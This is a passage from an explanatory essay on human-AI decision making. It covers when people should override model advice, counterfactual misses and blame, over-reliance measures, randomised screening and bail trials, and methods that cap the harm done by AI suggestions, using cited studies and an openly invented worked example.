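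Deferring to the model only when it says "no" settles 80 of the 114 disagreements correctly. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, a third judge taking a second look would have to be right about more than 70% of the disagreements to do better, and these are cases on which two fairly good judges have already disagreed.

The better arguments for human priority rest on considerations other than average accuracy, such as accountability. A doctor who has to answer for a diagnosis but can't change it has responsibility without control. Alur and colleagues, whose method helps decide how much to automate, caution that people can be critical for accountability even where a machine scores better. Accountability is a strong reason to have somebody in charge who can overrule the model, but a weaker reason to overrule it often, because a doctor can also be asked to account for ignoring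 a model that is usually right in such cases.

Another is that people need to be able to contest decisions about themselves. Someone who was denied a loan because of a mistake in their file needs a person who can hear the explanation and change the result. Neither the model nor the loan officer had that explanation when they first judged the case, so the counts from earlier disagreements don't settle who is right now. The same is true when a physician knows something unusual about a patient that isn't on the scan. The 80% figure is an average over disagreements in which people mostly had ordinary reasons for their answers. It should make a doctor hesitate to overrule the model on a hunch, but not when the doctor's reason is a fact that the model never received.

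Every rule in this section comes from past cases and may fail on a case unlike them. Debevoise & Plimpton give the example of a car that mistakes a harvest moon for a red traffic light. People often recognise at once that such a case is odd. This supports giving the human priority when somebody can identify a case as unusual, but not a general presumption in the human's favour. People also get unfamiliar cases wrong, and by definition nobody has error counts for them.

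In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) ask when an outsider, such as a patient or a regulator, has good reason to accept a decision that a person and an AI system made together. Researchers often judge such teams by *complementarity*, meaning that the team does better than either member alone. Ferrario and colleagues argue that this is a poor gold standard. It can be established only once the truth is known, so it can't help anyone decide whom to believe in the case in front of them. It is also relative, since two bad judges can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, and it doesn't account for the size of the gain or the effort it took.

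The invented set supports these claims. When all errors count equally, requiring both judges to answer "yes" achieves complementarity, with 68 errors against 78 and 104 for the judges alone. When a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, the same rule does worse than either judge. Ferrario and colleagues add that a gain for the whole group can hide a loss for part of it. Among the 40 positives who had had surgery in the earlier example, the human alone misses 5, but the rule misses 13.

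They propose treating a record of complementarity as one piece of evidence that the joint process is reliable. Other evidence includes whether the process remains stable when the software changes and whether the people using it are competent. On this view, a patient can have good reason to accept a result because of how the process has performed, even if nobody can fully explain the decision in their case. That seems right, and it applies to any rule for settling disagreements, including the rule that the human always wins. If a hospital gives its doctors the last word, patients are entitled to ask how often the doctors have been right when they overruled the model.

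## When the person sees the model's advice

The rules in the last section combine answers that the model and the human reached separately. At work, people often see the model's answer before they decide, and may change their own because of it. In that case, the 44 model-only errors in the invented set affect the outcome only where the person gives up a correct answer to follow the model.

Suppose that when the two disagree, the person switches to the model's answer half the time if the model is right and a quarter of the time if it is wrong. The person then corrects 35 of the 70 human-only errors and takes over 11 of the 44 model-only errors, so the total falls from 104 to 80. More generally, if a is the share of correct opposing advice that the person takes and b the share of wrong opposing advice,

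errors with advice = 104 − 70a + 44b.

Someone who can't tell good advice from bad follows both at the same rate, so their total errors lie between 78 (always following the model) and 104 (ignoring it). To make fewer errors than the model alone, the person has to recognise some of the wrong advice.

The 11 errors that the person adopts from the model are counterfactual misses, Lehner and Yeo's term for wrong decisions that the same person would have got right unaided. The term covers false alarms as well as missed positives.

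### Advice that misleads without being wrong

A counterfactual miss can occur even when the model is right. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviews Alex Moehring of Purdue University about an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with an AI tool. The tool alone outperformed about three quarters of them, yet seeing its assessments did not improve their accuracy on average. They became more accurate when the tool was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. According to Moehring, this happened because the radiologists gave the tool too little weight and treated its assessment as new evidence, although it came from the same X-ray.

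Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts this patient's chance at 40%. The model detects the same shadow and also reports 40%. If both have the same information, the chance is still 40% and the more likely answer is "no". But a radiologist who counts the shadow twice multiplies the odds by 2.67 a second time, arrives at 64%, and answers "yes". If the patient is healthy, the advice has caused a false alarm, although the model and the unaided radiologist were both right. In the eight-cell table, this case would be counted under "both right".

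A model can also mislead people by agreeing with their wrong answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with the help of AI systems, found that teams missed only 3.9% of their chances to be helped, but 64.5% when one AI had confirmed their wrong answer. A shared error is therefore worse than it looks in a table of separate answers, because the model's agreement can make the person less willing to listen to anyone else.

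### The counterfactual outcomes matrix

Lehner and Yeo call their table of aided and unaided decisions the counterfactual outcomes matrix. Their example is a clinic that uses AI to help read scans for cancer. All of its numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| Cancer | Diagnosis with AI | Diagnosis without AI | Patients per 1,000 | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 135 | none |
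| yes | yes | no | 25 | finds a cancer |
| yes | no | yes | 10 | causes a miss |
| yes | no | no | 30 | none |
| no | yes | yes | 90 | none |
| no | yes | no | 70 | causes a false alarm |
| no | no | yes | 90 | prevents a false alarm |
| no | no | no | 550 | none |

With the AI, the clinic misses 40 cancers instead of 55 and raises 160 false alarms instead of 180. Lehner and Yeo give each outcome a value: 2 for finding a cancer, −10 for missing one, −1 for a false alarm and 1 for a correct all-clear. The average per patient is then 0.18 without the AI and

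0.160 × 2 − 0.040 × 10 − 0.160 × 1 + 0.640 × 1 = 0.40

with it.

The clinic also cares about blame. If a review concludes that a clinician missed a cancer because of the AI, the clinic may be accused of unethically deferring to a machine and then sued. A cancer found because of the AI could bring good publicity, but hardly anyone investigates a correct diagnosis. Lehner and Yeo therefore give each effect of the AI an extra value that counts only if somebody discovers the effect.

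| Effect of the AI | Patients per 1,000 | Extra value if discovered | Chance of discovery | Average per patient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| finds a cancer | 25 | 5 | 1% | 0.001 |
| causes a miss | 10 | −30 | 80% | −0.240 |
| causes a false alarm | 70 | −2 | 10% | −0.014 |
| prevents a false alarm | 90 | 5 | 1% | 0.005 |

These add up to −0.248, which lowers the clinic's average from 0.40 to about 0.15, below the 0.18 it had without the AI. Patients are better off with the AI, but the clinic has a reason not to use it, and that reason comes almost entirely from ten patients in a thousand.

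Small changes to the inputs would reverse the conclusion. If a blamed miss cost 26 instead of 30, or if reviews discovered 70% of them instead of 80%, the clinic would do slightly better with the AI than without it. The calculation also assumes that a clinic that refuses the AI pays nothing for missing the 25 cancers it would have found. That is reasonable while few clinics use such software, but once many do, a patient's lawyer could run it on the old scan and show the court what it flags.

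Lehner and Yeo make a similar point about parole. If a more accurate algorithm replaces COMPAS, a widely used program for predicting reoffending, the discoverable failures will be people who committed a serious crime after the new algorithm helped to release them, and whom COMPAS would have kept in prison. Nobody will notice the crimes that the new algorithm prevented. If parole boards see both algorithms' recommendations for a while, COMPAS's failures will also become discoverable.

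How people use the AI also affects how many misses it can cause. In one of Lehner and Yeo's simulations, the AI decided every case on which it was confident, about 65% of the total, and clinicians decided the rest unaided. More frequent disagreement between the AI and the clinicians increased both the patients' gains and the clinic's losses, because disagreements produce both extra detections and AI-caused misses. In another simulation, the AI could decide only the cases it confidently classified as positive. It then caused virtually no missed cancers, and patients still gained up to 61% more than under full automation. Letting clinicians read the AI's explanations in the remaining cases improved diagnoses further, but AI-caused misses returned because clinicians sometimes accepted a wrong answer after reading the explanation.

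When the model gives only yes-or-no answers, this policy is the same as the earlier rule of answering "yes" if either the human or the model does. That rule always keeps the human's correct "yes" answers.

### Blame and hindsight

The Cruise accident fits the pattern of visible harm and invisible benefits. The pedestrian whom the taxi dragged was an identifiable victim, but nobody could identify the people whom the taxis would have hit if their accident rate had matched that of human drivers. About a year after the accident, General Motors ended its investment in self-driving taxis. Lehner and Yeo suggest that operators might draw attention to serious accidents that a robotaxi would have avoided.

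They call the accident a counterfactual miss because a human driver would not have dragged the pedestrian. People make such claims after they know what happened, when the right action seems more obvious than it was. A radiologist who knows where a patient's tumour was may see it at once on an old scan and sincerely believe that any competent reader would have caught it. Lehner and Yeo cite a malpractice case in which the plaintiff won more than $800,000, although the defence argued that only someone who already knew the tumour's location could have read the scan correctly.

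Experts also tend to overestimate their own unaided accuracy. Both biases make the AI seem to cause more misses and prevent fewer than it does. In the clinic example, clinicians would have missed 30 cancers with or without the AI. If hindsight makes ten of these look like the AI's fault, and reviews find them at the same 80% rate, the clinic's average falls from 0.15 to −0.09, even though the AI is no more harmful than before.

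A fairer test would mix the old scan with others and show them all to fresh readers who don't know the outcome and don't have the AI. If 12 of 20 find the tumour, an unaided reader had roughly a 60% chance of catching it, though with only 20 readers the 95% interval runs from 39% to 78%. That supports a claim about readers in general, but not the claim that this clinician would have caught it. Researchers could test the Cruise claim in a driving simulator, though people in a simulator may expect trouble.

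### Asking before and after the advice

To fill in the matrix directly, a researcher needs both decisions from the same person. The usual method is to ask for an answer, show the advice, and ask again. The researcher can then see every change of answer and count good and bad changes separately. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used this method in their age, reoffending and dating tasks.

The first answer may anchor the second, so a person who has answered "no" may reject advice they would have accepted had they seen it first. People may also put little effort into the first answer because they know they will get another try, which makes the advice look more helpful than it is. Some people would also change their minds on a second look without any advice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' data suggest that this is rare, since people whose first answer agreed with the aid changed their answer only about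 1.5% of the time. But seeing the aid agree would have discouraged them from switching, so a group that answers twice without advice is a better check.

The reverse order doesn't work because, as Lehner and Yeo point out, a clinician who has seen the AI find a cancer can't forget it and then give an unaided opinion. They suggest using different clinicians for the aided and unaided readings, which avoids anchoring but no longer shows what the same clinician would have done with and without the AI.

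Whether anchoring is a flaw depends on how people will use the model. If radiologists will record their own reading before they see the model's, anchoring is part of the procedure and the study should include its effect. If the model's marks will be on the scan from the start, a before-and-after study measures a different procedure from the one the hospital plans to adopt.

### Randomising the advice

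A researcher can instead decide at random which cases come with advice. The difference between the two groups' error rates estimates the net effect of the advice, free of anchoring. But each case has only one decision, so nobody observes a counterfactual miss. The two error rates only limit how many there can be, in the same way that separate error rates for a model and a human limit the model-only errors. If eA is the error rate with advice and eU the rate without it,

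max(0, eA − eU) ≤ counterfactual miss rate ≤ min(eA, 1 − eU).

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of this kind. The trial assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard reading by two radiologists (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). The AI helped decide whether one radiologist or two would read each examination. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

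Screening with AI therefore missed 19.5% of the cancers in its group. The AI could have caused anywhere from none to all of these misses. It caused none if two radiologists working without AI would have missed the same cancers. It caused all of them if the two radiologists would have found every one, in which case screening with AI also found an even larger number of cancers that they would have missed. Some AI-caused misses might not involve wrong advice, if the AI sent an examination to a single radiologist and a second would have spotted the tumour.

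The percentage is based on a small number of women. The missed cancers are *interval cancers*, which Gommers and colleagues define as those that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI, or about 82 women, and 1.76 per 1,000 without it. The AI may have caused anywhere from none to all of the 82 misses.

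Together with the sensitivities, these rates imply about 8.0 known cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.7 in the other. Random assignment should have made the groups nearly equal, so most of the extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed throughout follow-up after standard reading. Finding them raises sensitivity but does not lower the number of interval cancers, which fell by only 12%.

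The trial shows how much Lehner and Yeo's example depends on the number of misses the AI causes, which is hard to measure. Their illustrative sensitivities, 80% with AI and 72.5% without, happen to be close to the Swedish ones. They assumed 10 such misses per 1,000 patients, but the same sensitivities are consistent with any number from 0 to 40. With the other inputs unchanged, the clinic's average could be anywhere from −0.57 to 0.39.

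A larger trial would estimate the net effect more precisely, but it would not narrow the range of 0 to 19.5%, however many women it included. England has begun one that should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). To narrow the range, researchers would need to have the same images read again. They could mix the mammograms of the 82 women with ordinary ones and give them to pairs of radiologists who have no AI and don't know the outcomes. The share of the 82 women that the pairs recall would estimate the share of the misses that the AI caused.

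### What randomised advice showed in a bail court

Randomisation also avoids the selective labels problem when the aim is to measure a net effect, as in Ben-Michael and colleagues' bail trial. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 defendants are released without cash bail and return to court when the judge has no advice, and that 620 of another 1,000 are released and return when the judge has advice. The two groups should contain about the same number of people who would return if released. The judge therefore imposed unnecessary cash bail on about 20 fewer people in the second group, although nobody can identify them. This reasoning is valid only if advice affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, so it fails if the judge tells defendants their risk scores and they behave differently as a result.

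The advice changed some decisions. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 52% of cases after seeing the recommendation and 43% without seeing it. When the tool recommended release, the judge imposed cash bail in 11% of cases with the recommendation and 15% without. These shifts nearly cancelled out, leaving the overall rate of cash bail at about 25% in both groups. The judge's accuracy didn't significantly improve. The advice may have caused few counterfactual misses, or it may have caused many while correcting about as many other decisions. We can't tell which from the net effect on accuracy.

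The framework also assumes that advice in one case doesn't affect decisions in others, which may be false when people learn from a model's mistakes. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) had 611 people predict how much water two fictional crops would need. People had a simple rule for one crop, had to work out the other themselves, and could delegate either prediction to an AI. When the AI was excellent on the easy crop but made systematic errors on the hard one, people used it less on the easy crop too. When it was excellent on the hard crop but made errors on the easy one, they used it more on the hard crop. A model-only error can therefore lead a person to reject good advice on a different task later. A researcher who alternates advised and unadvised cases for the same person would miss some of this harm, because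 it would affect both groups of cases.

### Capping the harm

Some researchers try to limit counterfactual harm in advance. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) examines systems that shorten the list of possible answers and require the person to choose from it. Such a system causes harm when it removes a correct answer that the person would have chosen. In the experiments, every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm, and the systems with the highest average accuracy exceeded a harm limit of 0.01. In a yes-or-no task, the list can contain only one answer or both, so the system either determines the answer or gives no help.

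Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, leave the person free to ignore the list. The person proposes some answers, the AI responds with its own list, and they may go back and forth several times. Harm occurs when the person's list contains the right answer and the AI's doesn't. After each case, a threshold τ moves according to

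new τ = max(0, old τ + η(E − ε)),

where E is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if it didn't, ε is the highest acceptable rate and η is the size of the adjustment. A higher threshold makes the AI more reluctant to drop an answer that the person has proposed. Whatever people do, the rate of harm after T cases is at most

ε + (1 + η)/(ηT).

With a target of 5% and η = 0.1, that guarantees at most 16% after 100 cases and 6.1% after 1,000.

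If the person and the AI each give a single answer to a yes-or-no question, "harm" in this sense is a model-only error. The model in the invented set makes these errors at a rate of 4.4%, so it already meets a 5% target. To meet a 1% target, it would have to contradict the person much less often, and it would then correct fewer of the person's mistakes. The method limits how often the AI contradicts a correct answer, but not how often the person then abandons that answer.

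Noorani and colleagues measured how often people dropped a correct answer after seeing an AI's list of possible answers. Fifty people saw cluttered pictures for one second each and guessed how many shapes of a certain kind they contained, giving a range of three numbers. With one version of the AI, people whose range had included the right number dropped it 5.1% of the time when it was on the AI's list and 35.3% when it was not. The researchers could update the threshold immediately because they knew the true count, whereas a screening programme might have to wait two years to learn that it had missed a cancer.

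### Whose advice people take

In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiments, 305 people made unaided judgements, which were used to build the decision aids, and another 596 received advice. Each person in the second group judged 50 cases, with feedback on the first 25 and a bonus for correct answers on the rest. "Human-like" aids erred on the cases people found hardest, and "anti-human-like" aids erred on the easiest. The columns below for right and wrong advice are derived from the published regression.

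| Aid's errors | First answer disagreed with the aid | Took opposing advice | When it was right | When it was wrong | Gain in agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human-like | 26% | 43% | 47% | 34% | 10 points |
| Random | 44% | 31% | 37% | 21% | 13 points |
| Anti-human-like | 57% | 26% | 36% | 12% | 14 points |

People took opposing advice more often from human-like aids. They also rated these aids as more useful, more predictable and about 6 percentage points more accurate than the anti-human-like ones, although both kinds were equally accurate. But anti-human-like aids disagreed with people more than twice as often, so people changed more answers overall when using them. Final accuracy was slightly higher with the anti-human-like aids, but the difference barely reached statistical significance. Accuracy with these aids also fell further short of what was possible, because people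 rejected so much good advice.

The regression by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggests that an aid's similarity to people affects how well they tell good advice from bad, although the researchers see no evidence of this. People took right advice from anti-human-like aids 23 percentage points more often than wrong advice, compared with 16 points for random aids and 13 for human-like ones. The difference between anti-human-like and random aids is statistically significant. It probably arises because anti-human-like aids give their wrong advice on easy cases, where people trust their own answer. People rejected 88% of the wrong opposing advice from the aid whose errors were least like theirs. These results count against Estévez Almenzar's argument that errors unlike people's are riskier, at least when people can judge the case for themselves.

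The same reasoning complicates the main finding. Human-like and anti-human-like aids disagree with people on different cases, so people may have been responding to how hard the cases were rather than to the type of aid. Comparing only cases where both aids gave the same answer would help separate these explanations.

If the person in the invented set took right and wrong advice at the rates for random or human-like aids, total errors would fall from 104 to 88 or 86, still more than the model's 78. But those rates come from members of the public judging strangers' ages and dates, and a radiologist may respond differently to advice about a scan.

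A more recent experiment found little sign that people mind errors on easy tasks more than errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 when the errors were on easy diagrams and $0.25 when they were on hard ones, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.161). Errors on easy diagrams clearly lowered bids more only among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, and only when the tool made five errors.

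The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Participants in Anthis and colleagues' experiment were deciding whether to pay for a tool, and had no answer of their own for it to contradict. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, people could compare each piece of advice with what they already thought. If people resist anti-human-like advice mostly because they are confident in their own answers, we would expect resistance in the second experiment but not the first.

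### Counting over-reliance

Published rates of taking wrong advice vary widely, partly because researchers define them differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* counts it only when the person was initially correct, and reports it in 1.7% of those cases. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that people took wrong advice in 12% to 34% of the cases in which the aid disagreed with a correct answer.

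In the invented set, a person who follows the model in a quarter of the 44 cases where it wrongly opposes them makes 11 counterfactual misses. Those are only 1.2% of the 896 cases the person first got right, so a figure of 1.7% is compatible with people who give in quite often when a model contradicts them. If the person also stays with the wrong answer whenever the model shares it, they accept incorrect advice 45 times, although the advice changes the outcome in only 11 of those cases.

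The average can also hide dangerous situations. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the rate rose above 10% when several AIs agreed on the same wrong answer. Language models make many of the same errors, so people who consult two of them may often see them agree on a wrong answer.

### Recognising wrong advice

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an unplanned test of whether professionals notice bad advice. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. After the scoring tool went live in 2016, some of its inputs were wrong, so staff sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared both scores with what the staff did.

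The tool labelled the riskiest cases "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. They investigated 66% of the cases with this label, compared with 57% of those that had it only because of the fault. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. When investigators visited, they opened a case for more than half of the first group and only 15% of the second, which suggests that the staff were responding to real signs of risk.

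The staff had advantages that many users lack. They heard the call, could look up the correct records, and had learned to do the job without the score. The study doesn't measure counterfactual misses, because nobody knows what the staff would have decided about the same calls without a score. A score is also "wrong" here if it differs from the model's intended output, which may itself have been mistaken. The staff still investigated more than half of the cases with a false mandatory label.

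*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people got no feedback, how much they relied on an assistant was unrelated to its quality. They rated unhelpful assistants as less persuasive and more deceptive, but did not rely on them less. Participants' estimates of how often an assistant erred matched its quality only when feedback confirmed the errors. Many jobs provide little such feedback; a radiologist, for example, may never hear that another hospital found a cancer they had missed two years earlier.

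If a hospital tells its doctors how often the model is right when they disagree with it, they may take more of its good advice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' participants took opposing advice about 18 percentage points more often from aids that were 84% accurate than from those only as accurate as a majority of people. But Moehring's research suggests that doctors would still follow the model less than they should. In another of his experiments, fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the chance that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone, and they sometimes overrode it even when it was 95% sure.

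Moehring attributes the fact-checkers' mistakes mainly to overconfidence in their own information, and the radiologists' almost entirely to undervaluing the AI. One remedy for overconfidence is to show people their own record, and one for undervaluing the AI is to show them the model's. When a doctor and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so if the model is right in 80% of these cases, the doctor is right in the other 20%. Researchers could randomly show doctors either the model's percentage or their own and see which makes them reconsider more often.
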